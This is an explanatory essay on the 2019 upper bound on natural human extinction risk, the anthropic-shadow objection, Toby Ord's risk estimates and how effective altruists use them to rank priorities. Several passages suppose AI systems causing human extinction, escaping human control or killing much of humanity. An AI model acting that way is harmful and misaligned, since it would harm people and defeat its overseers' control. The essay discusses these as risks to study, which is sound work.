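# How the 2019 bound on natural human extinction is used to argue that human-made risks dominate

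## The 2019 bound and the evidence from human survival

People who study human extinction, the death of every human being, usually divide its possible causes into natural and human-made risks. Natural risks come from processes that do not depend on human activity, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Human-made, or anthropogenic, risks come from human activity, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or artificial intelligence (AI). Knowing which group is larger helps people decide where to direct limited money and research effort.

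A common argument that human-made extinction risk is greater than natural risk compares their track records. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, so the chance that natural causes wipe us out in any given century must be low. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI are too new for us to have comparable evidence that their risk is low. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes this argument in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an interview in which he explains it in centuries. If natural risk were 1% a century, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving 2,000 centuries (0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion). Many effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, rely on the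 argument when they set priorities. So do many longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

On the second step, Ord told the interviewers that our survival "doesn't show that the anthropogenic risks are high". It lowers any estimate of natural risk but leaves estimates of human-made risk roughly unchanged. Showing that human-made risks are high requires other evidence, such as the expert judgements in Ord's own table of risks.

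The mathematics behind the first step comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which calculates how high the natural extinction rate could be, given that we are still here. Ord had presented an early version of the argument in *Will we cause our own extinction?*, a talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on 24 April 2015. He used the fossil record to put natural extinction risk below 1% a century, and probably below 0.1%, and argued that human-made causes currently produce at least ten times as much risk.

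The bound covers only extinction. Ord's main concern in *The Precipice* is existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries is much weaker evidence about the risk of such a collapse, because civilisation did not exist for nearly all of that time.

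### Deriving the ceiling

Nobody can measure the human extinction rate directly, because humans have never gone extinct. One could add up the estimated chances that each known natural hazard would kill everyone, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that those chances are very uncertain and that the total might leave out hazards nobody has discovered. An estimate based on how long humans have survived avoids both problems, because our ancestors had to survive every natural hazard, known or not.

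The model assumes a constant extinction rate, μ, the chance of extinction per year. Studies of how long species last in the fossil record suggest that this is a good approximation for many kinds of organism. The chance of surviving at least *t* years is then

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where T is the total lifespan of the species. A high μ makes a long survival record very improbable. With *t* fixed at 200,000 years, the same formula gives the likelihood of each candidate rate, meaning how well that rate predicts what we observe. The authors compare every rate with a baseline of 10⁻⁸ a year, which is so low that survival to the present would have been 99.8% likely. The ratio is the relative likelihood.

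The strictest standard in the 2019 paper sets the bound at the annual extinction rate μ that would make humanity's survival for 200,000 years one-millionth as likely as it is under the baseline. Setting e^(−200,000μ) equal to one in a million and taking logarithms gives μ = 13.8 / 200,000 = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. A looser standard of one in ten gives μ = 2.3 / 200,000 = 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. Doubling the length of the survival record would halve both figures. For rates this small, multiplying the annual rate by 100 gives the risk per century almost exactly.

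| Survival record | Ceiling at relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Ceiling at relative likelihood 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (early *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 a year; 0.115% a century | 1 in 14,000 a year; 0.69% a century |
| 315,000 years (early *Homo sapiens*, Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 a year; 0.073% a century | 1 in 23,000 a year; 0.44% a century |
| 588,000 years (split from Neanderthals) | 1 in 255,000 a year; 0.039% a century | 1 in 43,000 a year; 0.23% a century |
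| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 a year; 0.0115% a century | 1 in 140,000 a year; 0.069% a century |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far below them. In the interview, Ord gives a rounder figure for the natural risk, less than 1 in 2,000 a century. This is lower than the bound of about 1 in 870 a century that the 200,000-year record supports at the one-in-ten standard. At a rate of 1 in 2,000 a century, humans would have had a 37% chance of surviving this long, so our survival is only weak evidence against that rate.

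If the rate varied, the same calculation caps its average over the whole period. Applying that average to the present assumes that natural hazards have not become more dangerous to us. Ord thinks they have, if anything, become less dangerous, because humans spent about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years on one continent and now live on many, with more crops and better technology. Hazards whose frequency or danger has changed over time are called non-stationary, and the bound does not cover those that have become more frequent or dangerous.

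### From relative likelihood to probability

A relative likelihood of one in ten means that our survival would be a tenth as likely at an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 as at a rate near zero. It does not mean there is a 10% probability that the rate is that high. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a judgement of how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the record.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that an annual extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 is ten times as plausible as a rate near zero. After accounting for 200,000 years of human survival, they would find the two equally plausible. For a rate of 1 in 14,000 to end up as plausible as a rate near zero, they would have had to start out thinking it a million times as plausible. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the same caveat, that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could still end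 up believing in one above the bound.

The choice of prior matters even among people who have no preferred conclusion. If the prior treats every annual rate from zero to 10⁻² as equally plausible, the probability that the true rate exceeds 1 in 87,000, given human survival so far, is 10%. If it instead gives equal weight to each order of magnitude between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻², the probability is about 0.6%. The abstract of the 2019 paper describes natural risk as "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000 a year and "likely" to be below 1 in 87,000. Both descriptions are fair for anyone whose prior is not extreme.

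### How old is *Homo sapiens*?

The 200,000-year figure rests on Omo I, a set of fossils from southern Ethiopia that researchers had dated to about 195,000 years ago. Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022) found that the fossils are older in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*. They chemically matched a layer of volcanic ash above the fossils to an eruption of the Shala volcano, which they dated to 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000. Because the fossils lie below the ash, this is a minimum age. Using 233,000 years in the formula lowers the two ceilings to about 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 101,000 a year.

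Redating can also suggest that a fossil is younger than previously thought. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (2026) places a partial skull from Florisbad, in South Africa, among the fossils from 300,000 to 243,000 years ago that first show arguable affinities with our species. Ecker, Richard and colleagues (2026) redated the site in *Non-analog environments supported early Homo sapiens in southern Africa*. Their quartz samples gave ages of about 205,000, 198,000 and 168,000 years for three sediment layers around the spring vent that held the skull. They still put the emergence of the species shortly before 300,000 years ago, so 200,000 years remains a cautious starting point.

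Other finds concern our deeper ancestry. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (2026) describes fossils about 773,000 years old from near the base of our lineage, and cites genetic evidence that it split from Neanderthals and Denisovans between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago. Hominides' *La nouvelle étude du crâne Yunxian 2 repousse les origines d'Homo sapiens* (2025) covers a study of the Yunxian 2 skull, which suggests that our lineage began to emerge more than a million years ago. A million-year record would put the one-in-ten ceiling at about 1 in 434,000 a year. The fossils in IFLScience's *Oldest Ever Homo Erectus Fossils Dating To 2 Million Years Old* (2026) fit the 2-million-year starting point that the 2019 paper already uses for the genus.

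None of this changes the bound much. How far back we count matters more, since counting from the origin of the genus instead of the species lowers the bound tenfold. But the longer record measures something slightly different, because several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years while the genus survived. Today the genus has only one species left, so the 200,000-year figures are safer to quote.

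### The selection-effect objection

An observation selection effect could bias the evidence from human survival, because only a species that has survived can look back on its own past. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raised the problem for cosmic disasters, noting that observers will always find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous the universe is. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) concludes from this effect that we tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

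Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the objection seriously enough to model it. They suppose that early humans had to pass some further threshold, such as language, writing or science, before they could study their own past. They call this "observerhood". They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate on the condition that humans reached observerhood before dying out. The result depends on how long observerhood takes, and they try four possibilities:

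- a single chance event that is equally likely in every year
- a single event that grows more likely over time, for example as populations grow
- a series of chance steps that must happen in order
- a fixed waiting time with no element of chance

When observers appear quickly, all four models reproduce the original bound. In the single-event model with a constant rate, the likelihood approaches (1 + μt)e^(−μt) instead of e^(−μt) as the expected wait for observers grows without limit. This raises the one-in-ten ceiling from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the one-in-a-million ceiling from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵. The bias stays below a factor of two even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear.

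In a dangerous world, the species that survive long enough to study their own history tend to be those that develop this ability early. If extinction typically comes within 1,000 years and the ability typically takes a million years to develop, nearly every species dies out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, because those that would have taken longer are already extinct. Their scientists would therefore find only a short history behind them. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that we do not live in a world like that.

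This reasoning does not apply when the waiting time is fixed, because no observers can appear early. If observers take exactly τ years to appear, the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)), and only the time since that threshold is evidence about the extinction rate. With τ at 190,000 years, a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year has a relative likelihood of 0.37, compared with 2 in a billion under the uncorrected formula. With τ at 200,000 years, every rate has the same likelihood, so the survival record provides no evidence about the rate. The multi-step and increasing-rate models approach the same result when their parameters make early observers extremely rare.

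The 2019 paper rejects the fixed-wait case as implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving a fixed wait of 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) It argues that anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also accept that science might by luck have developed within 10,000 years, which the fixed wait rules out. The increasing-rate model has to be almost as rigid to weaken the bound as much. It makes a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year only if observers have less than a one in a trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years, and only about a 1% chance within 100,000.

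They also offer some archaeological evidence. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of such behaviour in Africa go back 164,000 years. A gap of more than 100,000 years between human groups suggests that this behaviour does not develop on a fixed timetable. However, the gap is in art and toolmaking, whereas the ability to date fossils arrived very recently. Arden Koehler asked Ord whether a much younger species would have had time to become clever enough to ask the question. Ord granted that there are complications. He said that he does not rely on the theory of observer selection in the book, but that some versions of it, if true, would challenge parts of what he says.

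### Later work on the anthropic shadow

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the objection its usual name, the anthropic shadow, in 2010. In their main example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humans survive an eruption only 10% of the time. Of the periods that survivors can look back on, only 1 in 11 contains an eruption. The true chance is therefore 5.5 times the frequency in the record.

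Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. In a world like that, humans have a 55% chance of surviving each period, and about 6 chances in a million of surviving twenty. Anyone with a long survival record should therefore conclude that they probably do not live in such a world. The long survival lowers the estimate by as much as the anthropic shadow raises it, so the observed frequency is a good guide. Crisford had reached a similar result in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) with a shorter likelihood argument.

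Thomas then applies this to the 2019 paper and concludes that its bound needed no correction for selection. The paper's adjusted formula assumes that humans became observers and uses only their survival time as evidence about the extinction rate, μ. But humans had to survive to become observers, so the fact that they became observers is also evidence about μ. The likelihood that humans survive *t* years and become observers within that time is F(t) × e^(−μt), where F(t) is the chance that a surviving species becomes an observer within *t* years. F(t) does not depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare one extinction rate with another. The original bound is therefore unchanged, even if a species always takes 200,000 years to become an observer.

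Thomas illustrates this with an imagined Martian who studies Earth and whose existence never depended on human survival. The Martian can clearly treat 200,000 years without human extinction as evidence that the extinction rate, μ, is low. A human who knows the same facts differs only in knowing "I am the human", which Thomas argues has no bearing on μ.

Whether human survival is evidence about extinction risk depends on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence. In a discussion of the forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), Lukas Finnveden considered two planets that each face the same risk of catastrophe before a second period. The risk is either 50% or 10%, with each value equally likely beforehand. On one standard view, reaching the second period cuts the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 35.7%. On the main rival view, it falls to 38.5%. A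 full anthropic shadow, where survival is no evidence about the risk, would leave it at 50%. Trammell, a commenter, traced the small gap between the two views to a separate puzzle about how many observers will ever exist. Trammell and Finnveden agreed that a full shadow would probably require comparing oneself only with people at the same stage of their civilisation's history, a rule that Trammell had not seen anyone defend.

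Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still thinks that survival bias may hide natural dangers. He estimates that, in most plausible cases, these could make the time Earth remains habitable 10 to 100 times shorter, which would leave at least millions of years. Even if he is right, a rate of one sterilising catastrophe per million years would mean a risk of about 0.01% a century.

The bound needs no correction if Thomas is right. Even if he is wrong, the correction is less than a factor of two unless observers almost never arrive early. Other evidence weakens the objection further.

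### Checking the bound against other species and hazards

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their result with data that depend much less on our own survival. Fossil estimates of the extinction rate for mammals reach 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or μ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Genetic estimates, which some researchers criticize, are as low as 0.023 for mammals and range from 0.22 to 0.36 for primates. Among our closer relatives, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

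All these rates are well below the ceilings from the 200,000-year record. They are also evidence against the fixed-wait scenario. An extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would be more than 50 times the highest of these mammal estimates, and there is no obvious reason why humans would be so much more fragile. The rates give less support to the tightest ceiling, the 1 in 870,000 (1.15 × 10⁻⁶) a year from the genus record, because the highest mammal estimate is above it.

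Mass extinctions are rarer still. The five largest in the past 541 million years amount to less than one per 100 million years. Adding 13 smaller ones raises the rate to about one per 30 million years.

The 2019 paper also checks individual hazards, since any hazard that caused human extinction at a rate above the bound would refute it. Asteroids at least 1 km across strike about every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about every 6 million. Vast outpourings of lava called flood basalts occur about every 32 million years. Dangerous supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are 100 million years or more apart.

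Super-eruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, are the awkward case. One estimate puts them 1.1 million years apart, but a newer one puts them only 17,000 years apart. The newer rate, 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, is below the 2019 upper bound of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ but above the less conservative bound of 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall write that it exceeds the 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ bound. Their *Author Correction* (2019) changes only the funding acknowledgement, so the error remains in the published text.

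The frequency of super-eruptions does not weaken the argument, because the bound applies to extinctions and most super-eruptions do not cause one. At one every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it cut the human population sharply, but this is disputed, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most other great apes show no population crash from that time.

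## Expert judgement and the comparison in The Precipice

Humanity's survival record gives only an upper bound on natural extinction risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years. He is very confident that the risk is below 0.34% a century, because at that rate humanity would have had only about one chance in a thousand of lasting 2,000 centuries. His best guess is that it is below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives the 1 in 10,000 estimate immediately after the survival argument, but that argument alone doesn't support so low a figure.

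The rest of the reduction comes from looking at hazards one at a time. The five largest mass extinctions occurred at a rate of about one per million centuries. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million for the coming century, and from exploding stars at 1 in a billion. Nearly all of his natural total comes from super-eruptions, at 1 in 10,000. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of a super-eruption this century is about 1 in 200, so his estimate implies a 2% chance that one would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Humans have survived about a dozen super-eruptions, so we can rule out a very high chance of extinction per eruption, but we can't tell 2% from 0.02%.

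The natural total is therefore partly a judgement too. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point about natural pandemics, whose risk Ord also puts at 1 in 10,000. Thorstad writes in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* that the probability of an event ending humanity can be far smaller, even 1 in 10 billion, so the figure needs its own argument.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's table covers the hundred years from 2020. Every figure is for existential catastrophe, so it includes an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

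| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Environmental damage of other kinds | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
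| Super-eruptions | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks (without pandemics)** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| **All risks together** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

Ord's estimate of the total risk is about 1,700 times his estimate of the natural risk, and AI accounts for more than half of the total. He leaves natural pandemics out of the natural estimate because human activity has changed how they start and spread.

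Ord's 10% figure for AI is the product of two judgements. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century and that, if we do, there is about a 20% chance that we lose control of our future.

Ord rates engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones because people may design a pathogen to kill everyone. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them spread. Ord attributes little of the risk to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more infectious to study it, because the resulting pathogens are still fairly close to wild strains. He worries more about military programmes, and about cults that want to end humanity.

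Ord assumes in these estimates that people will respond to the dangers as they become obvious. If we carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. He told the interviewers that he had tried to "cordon off" his own estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that a reader could accept the book's arguments without accepting his estimates. He published them because a "serious" risk could mean anything from one in a million to something much higher.

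### What survival implies about new risks

Suppose someone starts out thinking that asteroids and AI each have a 1% chance of ending humanity in a given century. Learning that humans have survived 2,000 centuries of asteroids should make them cut their asteroid estimate drastically. It gives them almost no reason to change their AI estimate, because none of our ancestors faced advanced AI. AI now looks much more dangerous to them than asteroids, but only because the asteroid estimate fell. Someone who started with an estimate of one in a billion for AI would still hold it, and could reasonably go on thinking that natural risks are greater.

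Ord argues that a long record can reassure us about old risks but not about new ones. In his 2015 talk, he said it is very difficult to put an upper or lower bound on human-made extinction risk.

Our survival does offer a little evidence about some human-made risks. Ord granted in the interview that if humans survived past disasters because we are resilient, we may also be more resilient to new ones than we would otherwise think. Super-eruptions and nuclear war would both do much of their damage by putting particles into the stratosphere, which would cool the Earth and shorten growing seasons. Our survival of past super-eruptions is therefore some evidence that we could survive a nuclear winter, but much weaker evidence that we could survive an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI.

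It is easy to mistake a short record for evidence of danger. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, discusses a formula that engineers and statisticians use to estimate the chance of a failure that has never happened:

P = 1 / (3n)

where n is the number of periods that have passed without a failure. With 200,000 years of human survival, the formula gives an extinction probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The first nuclear weapon dates from 1945, which was 77 years before Baum's paper, so the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻³ a year for nuclear weapons. That is some 2,600 times as high, and would mean a 35% chance of extinction over a century.

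The whole gap comes from the difference between 200,000 years and 77 years. The calculation uses no information about blast, radiation or nuclear winter, so it would give the same estimate for any harmless invention of 1945. The estimate would also halve by 2099 if nothing happened before then, even if the world's arsenals grew.

Baum writes that this kind of reasoning has played a significant part in studies that rank natural risk far below human-made risk, including the 2019 paper and *The Precipice*. Ord did not use it for his nuclear estimate, however, which is 0.1% a century, about 350 times lower than the formula's estimate. Applying the 2019 method to 77 years gives a one-in-ten ceiling of 3% a year and a one-in-a-million ceiling of 18% a year. Ceilings that high rule out very little, so judging the danger of nuclear weapons requires studying the weapons and the people who control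 them.

### Comparing the estimates with the ceiling

A human-made risk above 0.69% a century, the strictest ceiling on natural risk, is almost certainly higher than natural extinction risk, even if we don't know the true natural rate. Ord's estimate of 10% for AI is 14 times that ceiling, and his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is nearly five times. If his AI estimate were ten times too high, the corrected figure of 1% would still be above the ceiling.

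Ord's figures include catastrophes that leave survivors, while the ceiling covers only extinction. Even so, AI extinction risk alone would exceed the ceiling if at least 7% of the AI catastrophes in his estimate were extinctions.

The comparison is much closer for nuclear war. Ord's estimate of 0.1% is ten times his total for natural risk and double his best-guess ceiling of 0.05%, but it is well below the 0.69% ceiling and slightly below the 0.115% ceiling at the looser one-in-ten standard. So even someone who accepts Ord's estimate can't conclude from the survival record alone that nuclear war is more dangerous than nature. They would also need evidence that natural risk is well below its ceiling, such as the low extinction rates of other mammals. The same is true of climate change. The claim that human-made risks dominate by a wide margin therefore depends mostly on AI and engineered pandemics,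 for which there is the least historical evidence.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to show that nuclear risk has exceeded the ceiling at least once. President Kennedy thought that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. They take the lower figure and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause human extinction:

1/3 × 0.001 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 3,000 for that year

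This rate is nearly five times the 2019 paper's most conservative ceiling of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and almost 300 times its lowest ceiling, which is based on the record of the genus *Homo*.

However, the calculation compares the most dangerous year of the nuclear age with an average over 200,000 years. If all the risk since 1945 fell in 1962, the average over the 81 years to 2026 would be 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about 0.04% a century. That is four times Ord's estimate of natural risk, but only a seventeenth of the strictest ceiling. Other years carried some risk too, so the average should be higher on these assumptions. But to reach the strictest ceiling, the chance of nuclear war would have to average 6.9% a year, which would leave about a 1 in 300 chance of getting through 81 years without one.

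The 0.1% figure is also a guess. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. If the true figure were 0.01%, even the risk in 1962 would fall below the strictest ceiling.

The 2019 paper's other example is the economist Martin Weitzman's rough suggestion of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people. That figure now looks too pessimistic. Ord told his interviewers that burning all known fossil fuel reserves would cause an estimated 9 to 13°C of warming, and in the 2024 talk he said that the worst emissions pathways had become less likely. The 2019 paper acknowledges that assessing human-made risk "relies far more on speculation" than assessing natural risk.

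### Disputes over the human-made estimates

Some critics object to assigning any probability to such events. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) calls Ord's review of natural risks rigorous, but says that anyone who announces a one-in-six chance of the world ending soon "has not a clue". The foundation is an advocacy group, but scientists have made the same complaint more carefully.

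In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, the data scientist Steven Stern (2023) distinguishes two ways probabilities can be good. They are well calibrated if events given a 1 in 6 chance happen about one time in six. They discriminate well if more likely events get higher probabilities than less likely ones. Nobody can check the calibration of Ord's total, because there is no set of past human extinctions to compare it with. There is at least some relevant data for asteroids. A 2022 calculation from the history of impacts on the Moon put the chance of an extinction-level strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, far below Ord's 1 in a million.

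Ord replies that he uses "probability" in a different sense, to express how strongly people should believe that a catastrophe will happen, given the best available evidence. He intends his figures only as orders of magnitude. Stern accepts that such numbers can rank the risks, though he would put AI much lower. A ranking is enough to say which risks seem largest, but comparing AI with the 0.69% ceiling requires an actual value, so Stern's objection is a serious problem for that comparison.

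Michael Aird, a researcher who admired the book, questioned whether even the orders of magnitude are reliable. Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which Aird found surprisingly confident for this subject. One reply is that Ord's range only reflects rounding to the nearest power of ten, which can change a number by a factor of up to about 3.2. This explains what Ord meant, but it doesn't show that he can know the right power of ten. An error of this size matters most for nuclear war. Tripling Ord's estimate would leave it below the strictest ceiling, and cutting it to a third would put it below 0.05%, his best guess for the natural ceiling.

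Aird also couldn't tell whether "unaligned AI" covered only systems that pursue their own goals against their operators, or also systems that make catastrophic mistakes or faithfully obey a malicious operator. If Ord meant only the first kind, his view implies a total AI risk above 10%.

James Fodor, another critic, argues that the estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are far too high. If humanity needs about 7,000 survivors to recover, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to cause extinction. The deadliest disease that spreads readily between people, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those it infects. An extinction-level pathogen would also need to spread quickly, go undetected long enough to evade quarantine, and survive in every climate. Improving one of these traits can weaken another. When virologists adapted a strain of bird flu with an estimated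 human death rate of 60% to spread through the air between ferrets, none of the six ferrets that caught it that way died.

Fodor adds that the makers would need to test their pathogen on many people without anyone noticing, and that very few groups want to kill everyone. Advances in biology also help people who develop vaccines and treatments. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, across a wide range of environments, and defeat our attempts to respond. It warns that new technology will probably make more devastating weapons possible.

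Ebola is a poor guide to the worst possible pathogen, because nobody designed it to kill as many people as possible. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, which would not require killing everyone. But Fodor's list of obstacles is a good reason to expect the risk of extinction alone to be much smaller than 1 in 30. If it were less than a fifth of that, the extinction risk from engineered pandemics would be below the strictest upper bound on natural extinction risk.

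Fodor points to AI's history of inflated expectations, from the 1950s to the expert systems of the 1980s. That history was a better reason for doubt in 2020 than it is now, because language models have improved so quickly since then.

A further objection is that if new technologies had a 3% chance of ending humanity, we should already have seen smaller disasters that killed, say, a tenth of the population. This objection is stronger for pandemics and wars, which come in many sizes, than for AI. An AI system able and willing to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone, so we may not see smaller disasters first. The most dangerous versions of these technologies also did not exist for most of the period in question.

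### Forecasts and updates since 2020

A forecasting tournament in 2022 collected estimates from a much wider group of 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction.

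Over the same 78 years, the strictest upper bound on the risk of natural extinction is 0.54%. Both medians are above this bound, though the superforecasters' median is less than twice as high. The experts' median for nuclear extinction alone was 0.55%, almost equal to the bound.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For natural causes, the superforecasters gave 0.05% and the experts 0.09%, against totals of about 9% and 20%. But "natural" excluded natural pathogens, as *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes about the matching extinction question. In a separate survey, the superforecasters gave a natural pathogen a 1% chance of killing that many people, slightly more than the 0.8% they gave an engineered one. Adding that 1% would bring natural causes to about a ninth of the superforecasters' total.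 Their forecasts for disasters on that scale therefore show a far smaller gap than Ord's factor of 1,700.

In his 2024 talk, Ord reviewed how four of the risks had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower half of the standard range of pathways and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction.

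Ord thought the outlook for pandemics was mixed. Scientists had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic and AI was making biological weapons easier to develop. He thought the outlook for AI was mixed too. Language models learn a great deal about human values from what people write, and they are not inherently agents that pursue goals, but the largest technology companies had begun racing each other. Developers have since built agents out of language models, as Ord expected, so it is now less reassuring that the models are not inherently agents. He gave no new probabilities because none of the risks had moved far enough to change his rounded figures much.

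Some prominent AI researchers have since given estimates as high as his or higher. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance of human extinction. This matches Ord's number for AI but is a stronger claim, because Ord's number also includes catastrophes with survivors.

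Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises another discussion, in which Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within 20 years at 20% and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Researchers like Hinton know the technology far better than most people, and their concern is a good reason to take the risk seriously. But they and Ord have read many of the same arguments, so their agreement on roughly 10% is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

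## How effective altruists and longtermists use the bound to set priorities

The argument that human-made risks outweigh natural ones was shaping career advice before the 2019 paper came out. An early example is *The case for reducing existential risks*, a 2017 article by 80,000 Hours, which helps people find careers that do a lot of good and of which Ord has been a trustee. The article cites an "upcoming paper" by Ord for the claim that all natural risks together are very unlikely to exceed a 1 in 300 chance of extinction per century. It suggests that the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next century is probably above 0.3%, which would make nuclear weapons more dangerous than all natural risks combined. It concludes that natural risks are "dwarfed" by human-caused ones. The version online in March 2026 still said all of this.

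The natural ceiling of 1 in 300 a century is sound, because at that rate humanity would have had only about a 1 in 800 chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. The nuclear step is weaker, because it compares the end of civilisation with a ceiling that covers only extinction. The article also gives no calculation for its 0.3% figure and calls the risk very hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours later added Ord's table to the same page, which lists nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, a third of the 0.3% the argument requires. The article's figure for AI supports its conclusion better. The article multiplies a 75% chance of human-level AI within a century by the 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome that AI researchers gave in a survey. The result, about 4%, is more than ten times the natural ceiling.

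The article recommends projects on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. It leaves out natural risks because they are much less likely and people already do a lot about some of them.

### Who cites the bound

The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, has a reference page called *Anthropogenic existential risk* that repeats the comparison of track records. It says this comparison is "generally believed to warrant the conclusion" that human-made risks are significantly higher, and cites the 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, among others. This goes further than Ord, who grants that the track records alone don't show human-made risks to be high.

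*Extinction of the human species*, the 2025 review, treats the bound more carefully. It presents the bound as one piece of evidence about natural hazards, without using it to rank the risks, and includes Baum's caution that modern civilisation has weaknesses our ancestors did not. However, it gives only the lowest of the 2019 upper bounds, 1 in 870,000 a year, which is based on the record of the genus *Homo*.

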